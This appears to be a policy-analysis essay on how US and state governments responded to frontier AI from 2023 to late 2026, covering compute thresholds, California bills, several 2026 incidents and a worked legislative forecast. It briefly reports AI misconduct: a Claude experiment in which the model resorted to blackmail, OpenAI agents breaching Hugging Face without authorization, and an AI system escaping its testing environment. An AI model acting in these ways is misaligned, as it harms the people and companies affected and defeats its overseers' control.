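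By June 2025 members of a House committee on China were asking witnesses about losing control of superintelligent systems, and one raised an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had resorted to blackmail. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* found this wave of concern more serious than the one in spring 2023. That month Republican leaders were also seeking a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal.

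### What a compute threshold counts

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, while it processes examples. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic this takes, in floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. For a typical language model, the total is roughly:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) in training, so training it took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 is about 30 times that, and the American one of 10^26 about 300 times. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, 10,000 such chips would reach the European threshold in under 12 days and the American one in about 116 days.

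Legislators used this total, which measures the computation used to train a model, as a proxy for what the model could do. Virginia legislators had set a threshold for face recognition based on measured performance, because NIST already ran a suitable test. There was no agreed test for whether a general-purpose model was dangerous.

Compute was easier to use in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that there are accepted ways to measure it, that developers can estimate it before they build a model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests of dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought to test for. Compute thresholds also had a political advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that they place little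 burden on the industry, because only a few companies can train models at this scale and they do it only once or twice a year.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute predicts danger badly. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models that would once have exceeded it. It can also cover too many models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the leading developers would pass a threshold set ten times above their largest model in about 20 months.

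Thresholds also cover only part of the computing that makes a model useful. Developers increasingly improve results by using more computing when a finished model produces an answer, a stage called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold applied to training and none imposed a duty on inference.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute should only be the first filter. It is easy to count and identifies the few developers worth examining, they argue, and tests of the models' abilities can then show how much concern is warranted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold and use broad ability tests to check that it still makes sense.

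The reply works well against the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm means some paperwork for a large company. It is much weaker on dangerous models below the threshold, which the filter never sends for testing. Thresholds would also probably have missed the software behind the harms to Berry, Mani and the New Hampshire voters, because tools that clone a voice or alter a photograph need far less training than the largest language models. Thresholds address large-scale dangers and do not replace rules like the Take It Down Act.

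### The executive order and the European threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. That was a shorter delay than for either of the statutes that followed harm to a victim. The order, written by White House staff, required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. No incident involving such a model prompted it.

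*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the order with showing that such reporting was workable. But American, European and British authorities relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

Biden's executive order on AI needed no vote in Congress, so a later president could easily revoke it. Trump, whose party had promised repeal in its 2024 platform, did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The repeal followed an election, and neither a new finding about AI nor an incident explains it.

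The European threshold has lasted longer because it is in a statute. The AI Act, which also limits live face recognition, gained its rules for general-purpose models in negotiations after ChatGPT's release. The final act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which its developer must assess and reduce. These duties took effect in August 2025.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

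California's first attempt to regulate the largest models also did not follow a disaster. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included Encode, which also backed the Take It Down Act, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down and pay for outside audits.

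Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, and several colleagues urged Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which is the main argument against compute thresholds.

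In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote Lofgren's letter and Newsom's message and argue that such a standard favours risks that have already hurt someone. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Casper and his colleagues propose that governments first pass rules that produce evidence, such as duties to disclose. They also quote a counterargument from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that there is no past data from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

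This dispute helps explain why Encode won one of its campaigns and lost the other. Cruz could ask Berry to testify about her own pictures, while supporters of SB 1047 had only forecasts of harm. The campaigns also differed in industry support. Meta and Snapchat supported the Take It Down Act, but several large AI companies fought SB 1047, which would have imposed potentially expensive duties on them.

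After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended against thresholds based on compute alone. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept 10^26 operations to define which models it covered but placed the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Capability thresholds therefore entered the law indirectly, through frameworks in which each company sets its own.

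SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped the outside audits and the shutdown requirement, so it is close to the evidence-producing rule that Casper and his co-authors wanted. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. There had still been no AI catastrophe, so a law on the most capable models could pass without one, but it had to require much less of the companies.

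Newsom made the same choice on chatbots, where there were victims. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless companies could show the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. He wrote that the bill might lead to a "total ban" on such products. In both areas he signed a bill requiring companies to publish safety procedures and vetoed a stricter one. SB 243 goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it lets injured users sue, while only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53.

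## Frontier AI in 2026, a new capability, a breach and a resignation

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, supporters of rules for the most capable models could point only to forecasts of harm, but in 2026 they could point to events. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. In July OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without authorization. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over concerns that it and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

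The three events look like a capability milestone, a public incident and an act of advocacy, and all happened within about five months. The table shows how long federal officials and legislators took to respond. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and a bill responding to the breach was public by July 23, so the table gives ranges for that event.

| Trigger | Response | Date | Days after the trigger |
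|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, 7 April | White House floats and drops a review before release | 5–6 May | 28–29 |
| Mythos | Demonstration for a House committee; letter from 35 members of Congress | 13 May | 36 |
| Mythos | Executive order creates a voluntary scheme | 2 June | 56 |
| Mythos | Government blocks Mythos worldwide | By mid-June | Under 70 |
| Breach, July | "Kill switch" bill | By 23 July | 22 at most |
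| Breach | Two senators write to OpenAI | 10 September | 49–71 |
| Breach | Senate hearing | 30 September | 69–91 |
| Resignation, 8 September | Report of Senate talks on a bill | 10 September | 2 |
| Resignation | The same two letters | 10 September | 2 |
| Resignation | The same hearing | 30 September | 22 |

### Mythos, April to June

Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of technology, finance and security organisations so that they could fix their software first. The Firefox browser team used it to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026). Officials could grasp that figure more easily than a miss rate at a stated threshold. But *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) instead attributes the government's concern to warnings from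 major companies with early access that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure.

The government was in a poor position to judge for itself. In March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

On 5 May Politico reported that the White House was circulating a 16-page draft order that included a review of the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, Trump's senior economic adviser, said that such models should be released, like new drugs, only "after they've been proven safe". That evening the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Bailey counted 48 hours between the idea's appearance and its withdrawal.

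Mythos may not have prompted all of this work. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes a related plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. One of the story's two sources said the plan was in the works before Mythos came out.

Anthropic's executives demonstrated the model to the House Homeland Security Committee on 13 May, the same day as the letter from 35 members of Congress. In GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, a committee aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed such models themselves, to find weaknesses before criminals or foreign governments did. Axios reported that the White House was also looking for ways around its own ban on agencies using Anthropic's products. The same capability led some officials to want restrictions and others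 to want access. Officials had likewise used the 2002 face recognition tests to decide what to buy.

On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Participation was voluntary. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the order followed pushback from people aligned with Silicon Valley.

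Less than two weeks later the administration changed course. It banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from publicly releasing its latest model because it feared similar risks. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

The ban did more than anything else in the table to force companies to act. Like New Jersey's order against Clearview, it needed no vote, named particular products and was short-lived. It set no general rule, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority. Based on reports of personality clashes, they also suspect that a company's relations with the government mattered at least as much as safety. Anthropic said the vulnerability behind the ban was common in many openly available models. If that is right, a capability gain alone does not explain why the government singled out Mythos.

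The voluntary scheme is also hard to classify, because the public has not seen its terms. The White House gave a handful of companies an outline in August, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

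### The Hugging Face breach

Congress reacted to the breach faster than it had to Mythos. On 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. On 24 August, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add AI containment language to a wider bill because of the breach and have a committee take up that bill in September.

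Senators wrote to OpenAI about the breach on 10 September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation and asked 16 questions. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the breach extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

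Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider holding companies liable without proof of fault (strict liability) when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

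Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". The ranking Democrat, Andy Kim, worried that many incidents never become public. Police secrecy about face searches had caused the same problem in 2019, when witnesses could not cite a case of wrongful arrest.

Senators disagreed about China, not about the breach. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared a competitive disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

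The victim was a company, and none of the five witnesses whom Liu quotes came from it. Elliston Berry had spoken for the Take It Down Act, whereas at this hearing experts explained what might come next. The courts may act on the breach before Congress does. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking an injunction against unauthorized access rather than money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

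### A resignation, and a company asking for rules

On 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. Several other current and former employees of the two companies publicly expressed fears about the companies' products that week, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

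Two days later the news site Semafor reported that three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, whose staff had drafted the Take It Down Act; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to LaCasse, Semafor's sources said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill and that the bill could appear within a week.

That account needs some discounting. Coxon may well have made the talks urgent, but he can't have started them. Thune told reporters on 15 September that he was continuing to work with Klobuchar. Aides said the text built on a bill the two had already moved through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). People negotiating a bill also have a reason to connect it to the week's biggest story.

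OpenAI began publicly lobbying Congress on 9 September, the day after the resignation. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, set out a strategy that included mandatory national safety requirements and global standards, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The company emailed the same message to congressional offices. A lobbying campaign is hard to prepare in a day, so OpenAI had probably planned this earlier, and the breach had given it a reason to do so apart from the resignation. Large AI companies had fought SB 1047 two years before, but now one of them was asking for binding federal rules.

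Others used the moment to propose going much further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders also arranged a closed briefing for colleagues. The planned speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

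### What Congress did with the attention

By 14 September members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026). That day Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He found it suspicious that industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, so OpenAI's lobbying may have made him less receptive. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China.

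Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the Thune bill, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly lunch on 15 September. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections.

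Trump had dismissed the alarm, but within two weeks, on 29 September, he signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). A simple tally of enactments would give this order the same weight as a ban on police face searches.

On the same day, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with the administration, which contained four commitments but no dates. Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a task force on super intelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence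 Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that came in December. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

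Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by 4 December, but the content of the bills had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious ones. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
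| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need a licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

In September the FRONTIER Act was a bipartisan bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and neither do the other two bills. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, is not formally on the new version. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three. The Thune and Klobuchar bill is not on the list.

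The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and his colleagues think this delay is the act's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing.

The annual defence bill, which had included most of the AI provisions Congress enacted up to 2025, was also unfinished in mid-October. The House had passed its version, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had acted, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

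The Mythos announcement came 241 days before 4 December. The Take It Down Act and California's SB 243 each became law almost 600 days after the harm it addressed, so it is too early to conclude that the events of 2026 will not lead to a statute. The election may matter more to what happens next than any of the three events, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and some, including Ted Lieu of California, want a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses.

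### What Illinois and California enacted

Illinois and California did pass laws. In July the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. By mid-September Newsom had signed two California bills. SB 813 requires the state to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the law covers.

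All of these bills were introduced before the events that seem to explain them. California's legislators introduced both of theirs in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos. Illinois numbers its bills in order over a two-year session, so SB 315 must also date from early 2025. However, legislators there often replace a bill's entire text later, and its AI provisions may be newer.

The legislative calendar also rules out some causes. Illinois legislators normally finish their main session by the end of May, so they almost certainly passed SB 315 before the breach. California's session ended on 31 August, eight days before Coxon resigned. Mythos could have influenced the final votes in both states, and the breach could have influenced California's.

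The 2026 laws restore a role for outside assessors, which California dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. They contain no shutdown requirement, the "kill switch" that Lieu wants in federal law. Like Boston's face recognition ban, they were already advancing through the legislative process when the news broke.

### How far the triggers come apart

Dates alone can hardly separate the effects of the three events. The 90-day rule that seemed to explain the face recognition votes would cover almost every day from 7 April to 7 December, so almost any official act in those eight months would count as a response to at least one of them. The only possible gap is a couple of weeks in July, between the end of Mythos's 90 days and OpenAI's disclosure.

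The individual events are also mixed. Mythos was a real advance, since Mozilla's engineers used it to fix bugs. But Anthropic decided when to announce it, who could try it and which legislators would watch it work. If the company had quietly kept the model for its own use, Washington would probably have taken no interest until somebody used a similar model in an attack. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call this "governance by streetlight", because officials respond only to what developers let them see. NIST, by contrast, published its face recognition results whether or not the developers liked them.

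The Hugging Face breach was evidence of capability as well as a harm. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced AI, writing that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. The breach alarmed senators because the agents succeeded, whereas the harm in the face recognition cases came from the software's errors. Robert Williams went to jail because the software picked the wrong man, so his arrest was an argument that it did not work well enough. When agents cause harm by succeeding, the capability and incident explanations predict the same response, so the senators' stated reasons cannot show which explanation applies.

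Both senators cited the breach in their letters of 10 September, but they wrote at least seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed it and two days after Coxon resigned. ABC News reported that lawmakers also appeared to be responding to Coxon. The senators probably wrote because of the breach, and the resignation probably explains the timing. Subramanyam's push in August, before Coxon resigned, shows that the breach alone could prompt legislators to act, though perhaps fewer of them.

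A better test is whether each proposal existed before the events. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, so none of the three events prompted it. The Thune and Klobuchar bill was older still. The containment language that Subramanyam wanted did respond to the breach. In the case of Mythos, the draft order, the voluntary scheme and the ban all came before the breach and the resignation, so neither event can explain them. But officials might have been finishing work they had begun before April, as Axios's source said of the Pentagon plan.

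On this evidence, Mythos led the White House to issue an executive order and a ban in under 70 days, the breach led to new bill text, and the resignation mostly sped up talks that were already going on. Congress had passed no law in response to any of the three events by early December. This fits the earlier finding that officials can act on news fastest when they need no vote.

### The cryptography disclosure of December

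Most secure connections on the internet rely on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Both depend on mathematical problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, chosen to stay hard even for a future quantum computer.

The US government was already moving to the new methods. On 22 June Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up the change, and two days later the White House budget office (OMB) explained how to carry out the order in its memo *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, the deadline for critical systems was the end of 2030.

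On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, told the owners of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. The advisory, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, attributes the new urgency partly to discoveries that frontier AI companies had disclosed to the government. The same day, eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to move as soon as possible.

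Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained why. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

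EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported the NSA's warning alongside a separate joint statement that found no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat. The warning is consistent with these assessments because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can, and large organisations need years to replace their systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

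This is a purer case of capability driving policy than Mythos, since there had been no known attack and no campaign was demanding action. The response time can't be measured from public dates in the usual way, because the NSA acted three days before the companies announced their discoveries. The real delay began when the companies told the government, and they have declined to publish exactly when they made the discoveries.

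The response was quick partly because a remedy was ready. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already held new standards, an executive order and a deadline, all prepared for quantum computers, and AI gave them a more urgent problem to solve. No comparable set of tested remedies existed when Mythos appeared. The NSA's advisory added urgency to the existing policy but did not create a new law.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins had warned in July that if a company found a dangerous capability in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell a government that had just banned Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose releases the government had blocked in June, reported the cryptographic weaknesses anyway. They had strong reasons to, because their own systems depended on the same cryptography and a replacement already existed. Neither reason would apply to a company that found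 its model could help design a biological weapon.

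## Forecasting frontier AI policy from this record

The NSA could hurry the owners of sensitive networks towards new cryptography without a vote, while Congress had passed no law on frontier AI after eight months of alarm. Anyone forecasting AI policy therefore has to predict separately whether attention will rise, whether a rule will pass and what the rule will say. Five indicators recur in the record, and each helps with some of these forecasts more than others.

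| Indicator | Will attention rise? | Will a rule pass? | What will it say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Good sign | Helps, but Detroit renewed its contract despite two | Fair guide, though Illinois wrote a rule far broader than its incident |
| Ready bill text | Poor guide, since texts can lie unused for years | Good sign, as in Oakland | Best guide |
| Favourable legislature | Weak guide, since both parties held hearings | Good sign in cities and states | Fair guide |
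| Organised opposition | Little effect | Good sign that it won't | Good guide to which duties will disappear |
| Election | Good sign when committees change hands | Cuts both ways | Cuts both ways, as with Biden's revoked order |

### Victims, texts and the new Congress

Bills on harms with sympathetic victims have gone furthest in Congress. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, had 27 bills under civil liberties and consumer protection. Congress had enacted one, the Take It Down Act, and the Senate had passed another, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The other 25 had not moved beyond introduction. In June the House also passed a children's online safety package that included rules for chatbots. But sympathetic victims don't guarantee progress, since three of the 25 stalled bills also dealt with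 sexual images made with AI.

A panel at a privacy conference in Dublin expected the same pattern to continue. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reports that Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and thought more incidents would bring more regulation. Another speaker, Simon MacDougall of the software company ZoomInfo, noted that the biggest event is not always the one that produces new rules.

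The FRONTIER Act is an example of an incident occurring when a draft bill already existed. The act grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

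Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower bill on 23 July. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The escape gave the sponsors a better argument for a bill they had been preparing for weeks, but the House had not voted on it by September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and that no further action had followed by then.

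The election changes the forecast for attention most. Biometric Update wrote in April that a Democratic House would gain subpoena power and control of the committees, so oversight would come first, while Senate procedure, lobbying and the president's veto would still limit legislation. Congress is therefore almost certain to hold more hearings on AI in 2027. A forecaster should still choose the measure of attention beforehand, and committee hearings are a better measure than mentions in speeches.

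Enactment is harder to forecast. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, and that this leaves room for a modest law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expects the best chance of enactment to come right after the midterm elections and to end with the next primaries.

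California's governor twice signed a bill that made companies publish safety procedures and vetoed a stricter one. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have required model documentation, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. If Congress passes a law by the end of 2027, it is much more likely to impose duties of this kind than to require licences or a pause. The hardest part to predict is whether the law would override state laws, because the two parties' versions differ most on that.

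### A worked example for the end of 2027

This forecast asks whether a federal statute that puts enforceable duties on the developers of frontier models will become law by 31 December 2027. Executive orders and voluntary accords do not count. As of 5 December 2026, 391 days remain. The probabilities below are illustrative and show how to build and test an estimate.

The obvious base rate is the share of bills that become law. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* counts 19,315 measures introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress, of which 275 (1.4%) completed the process. By mid-2026, 101 (0.6%) of the 16,767 measures introduced in the next Congress had done so.

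The chance that at least one bill passes depends on how many bills one counts. If each had an independent 1.4% chance, the total would be 4% for three serious bills and 51% for 50 bills. But bills on one subject are far from independent, since the same leaders and the same president can stop them all.

Counting years works better. Congress passed no such law in 2023, 2024, 2025 or, as of early December, 2026. One could still pass in the fifth year, and a common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, allows for this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or about 17% for the next year.

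The next step is to adjust for politics and for a new incident. This is easiest to do in odds, and 17% is odds of 1 to 5.

- Politics: assume that the Democratic majorities and the likely veto cancel out, which leaves the odds at 1 to 5.
- Chance of a new incident: assume a 50% chance that an incident at least as prominent as the Hugging Face breach happens early enough in 2027 to matter.
- Effect of the incident: assume that it doubles the odds to 2 to 5, or about 29%. A larger effect would be hard to defend, because three events in 2026 produced no federal statute by December.

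Weighting the two cases by how likely each is gives an estimate of 0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 29%, or about 23%. This slightly double-counts incidents, because some of the four years behind the base rate also had prominent incidents.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without a law | Four, since 2023 | Ten, since 2017 | 12% |
| What counts | Duties on frontier developers | Also narrower laws like the Take It Down Act | 42% |
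| Politics | No net effect | Halves the odds | 13% |
| Politics | No net effect | Doubles the odds | 37% |
| Chance of an incident | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Chance of an incident | 50% | 80% | 26% |
| Effect of an incident | Doubles the odds | No effect | 17% |
| Effect of an incident | Doubles the odds | Multiplies the odds by five | 33% |

The forecast depends least on how often incidents happen. If an incident doubles the odds, as assumed here, raising the chance of one from 20% to 80% moves the estimate by only seven points. If an incident multiplied the odds by five, the same change would move the estimate from 23% to 43%. People who disagree about this forecast should therefore discuss how incidents affect legislatures before discussing how many to expect.

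The definition of the law affects the estimate more than anything else in the table, and it is purely a choice of wording. The estimate ranges from 4% if every other assumption is set against a law to 59% if every one is set to favour it.

The Take It Down Act and California's SB 243 took almost 600 days to go from harm to law. At that pace, a law prompted by Mythos would arrive in late November 2027, and one prompted by the Hugging Face breach in February or March 2028. An incident that has yet to happen could speed up an existing bill, but could not lead to a new one becoming law by the deadline.

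Every pending bill also expires when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors must reintroduce their bills. A reintroduced bill can still become law quickly. Ted Cruz had to reintroduce the Take It Down Act in January 2025, and it became law about four months later.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Several forecasting sites have asked similar questions. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance of a qualifying law before 2026, and Congress passed none. To qualify, a law had to impose binding requirements that named AI. The question's background note excluded the Take It Down Act because that act deals with publishing content.

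Traders on the betting site Polymarket staked about $129,000 on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill in 2025. It did not, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* Forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a 3% chance that the Senate would pass a moratorium on state AI rules as part of that year's budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

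These forecasts were right, but they are weak evidence of skill, because always answering no would have done at least as well. We don't yet know whether forecasters can predict the year in which a law passes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), raises a similar problem with forecasts of AI progress, where too few questions have resolved to check anyone's calibration.

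The State of AI Report, an annual review that publishes predictions and scores them, succeeded at a harder forecast. In 2025 it predicted that the administration would use executive action against state AI laws and that the courts would ultimately decide the matter. The order came within two months. The reasoning was that the 99–1 vote had closed the route through Congress, but the administration still wanted to override the states.

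More recent questions were still open when their sites last recorded a probability.

| Question | Site | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Law restricting AI products by January 2027 | Kalshi | 32%, March 2026 |
| AI safety bill before 2027 | Polymarket | 30%, May 2026 |
| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | 21%, July 2026 |
| Federal law overriding state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | Manifold | 38%, November 2025 |
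| Mandatory safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | 35%, August 2025 |

The figures come from Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* and Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025).

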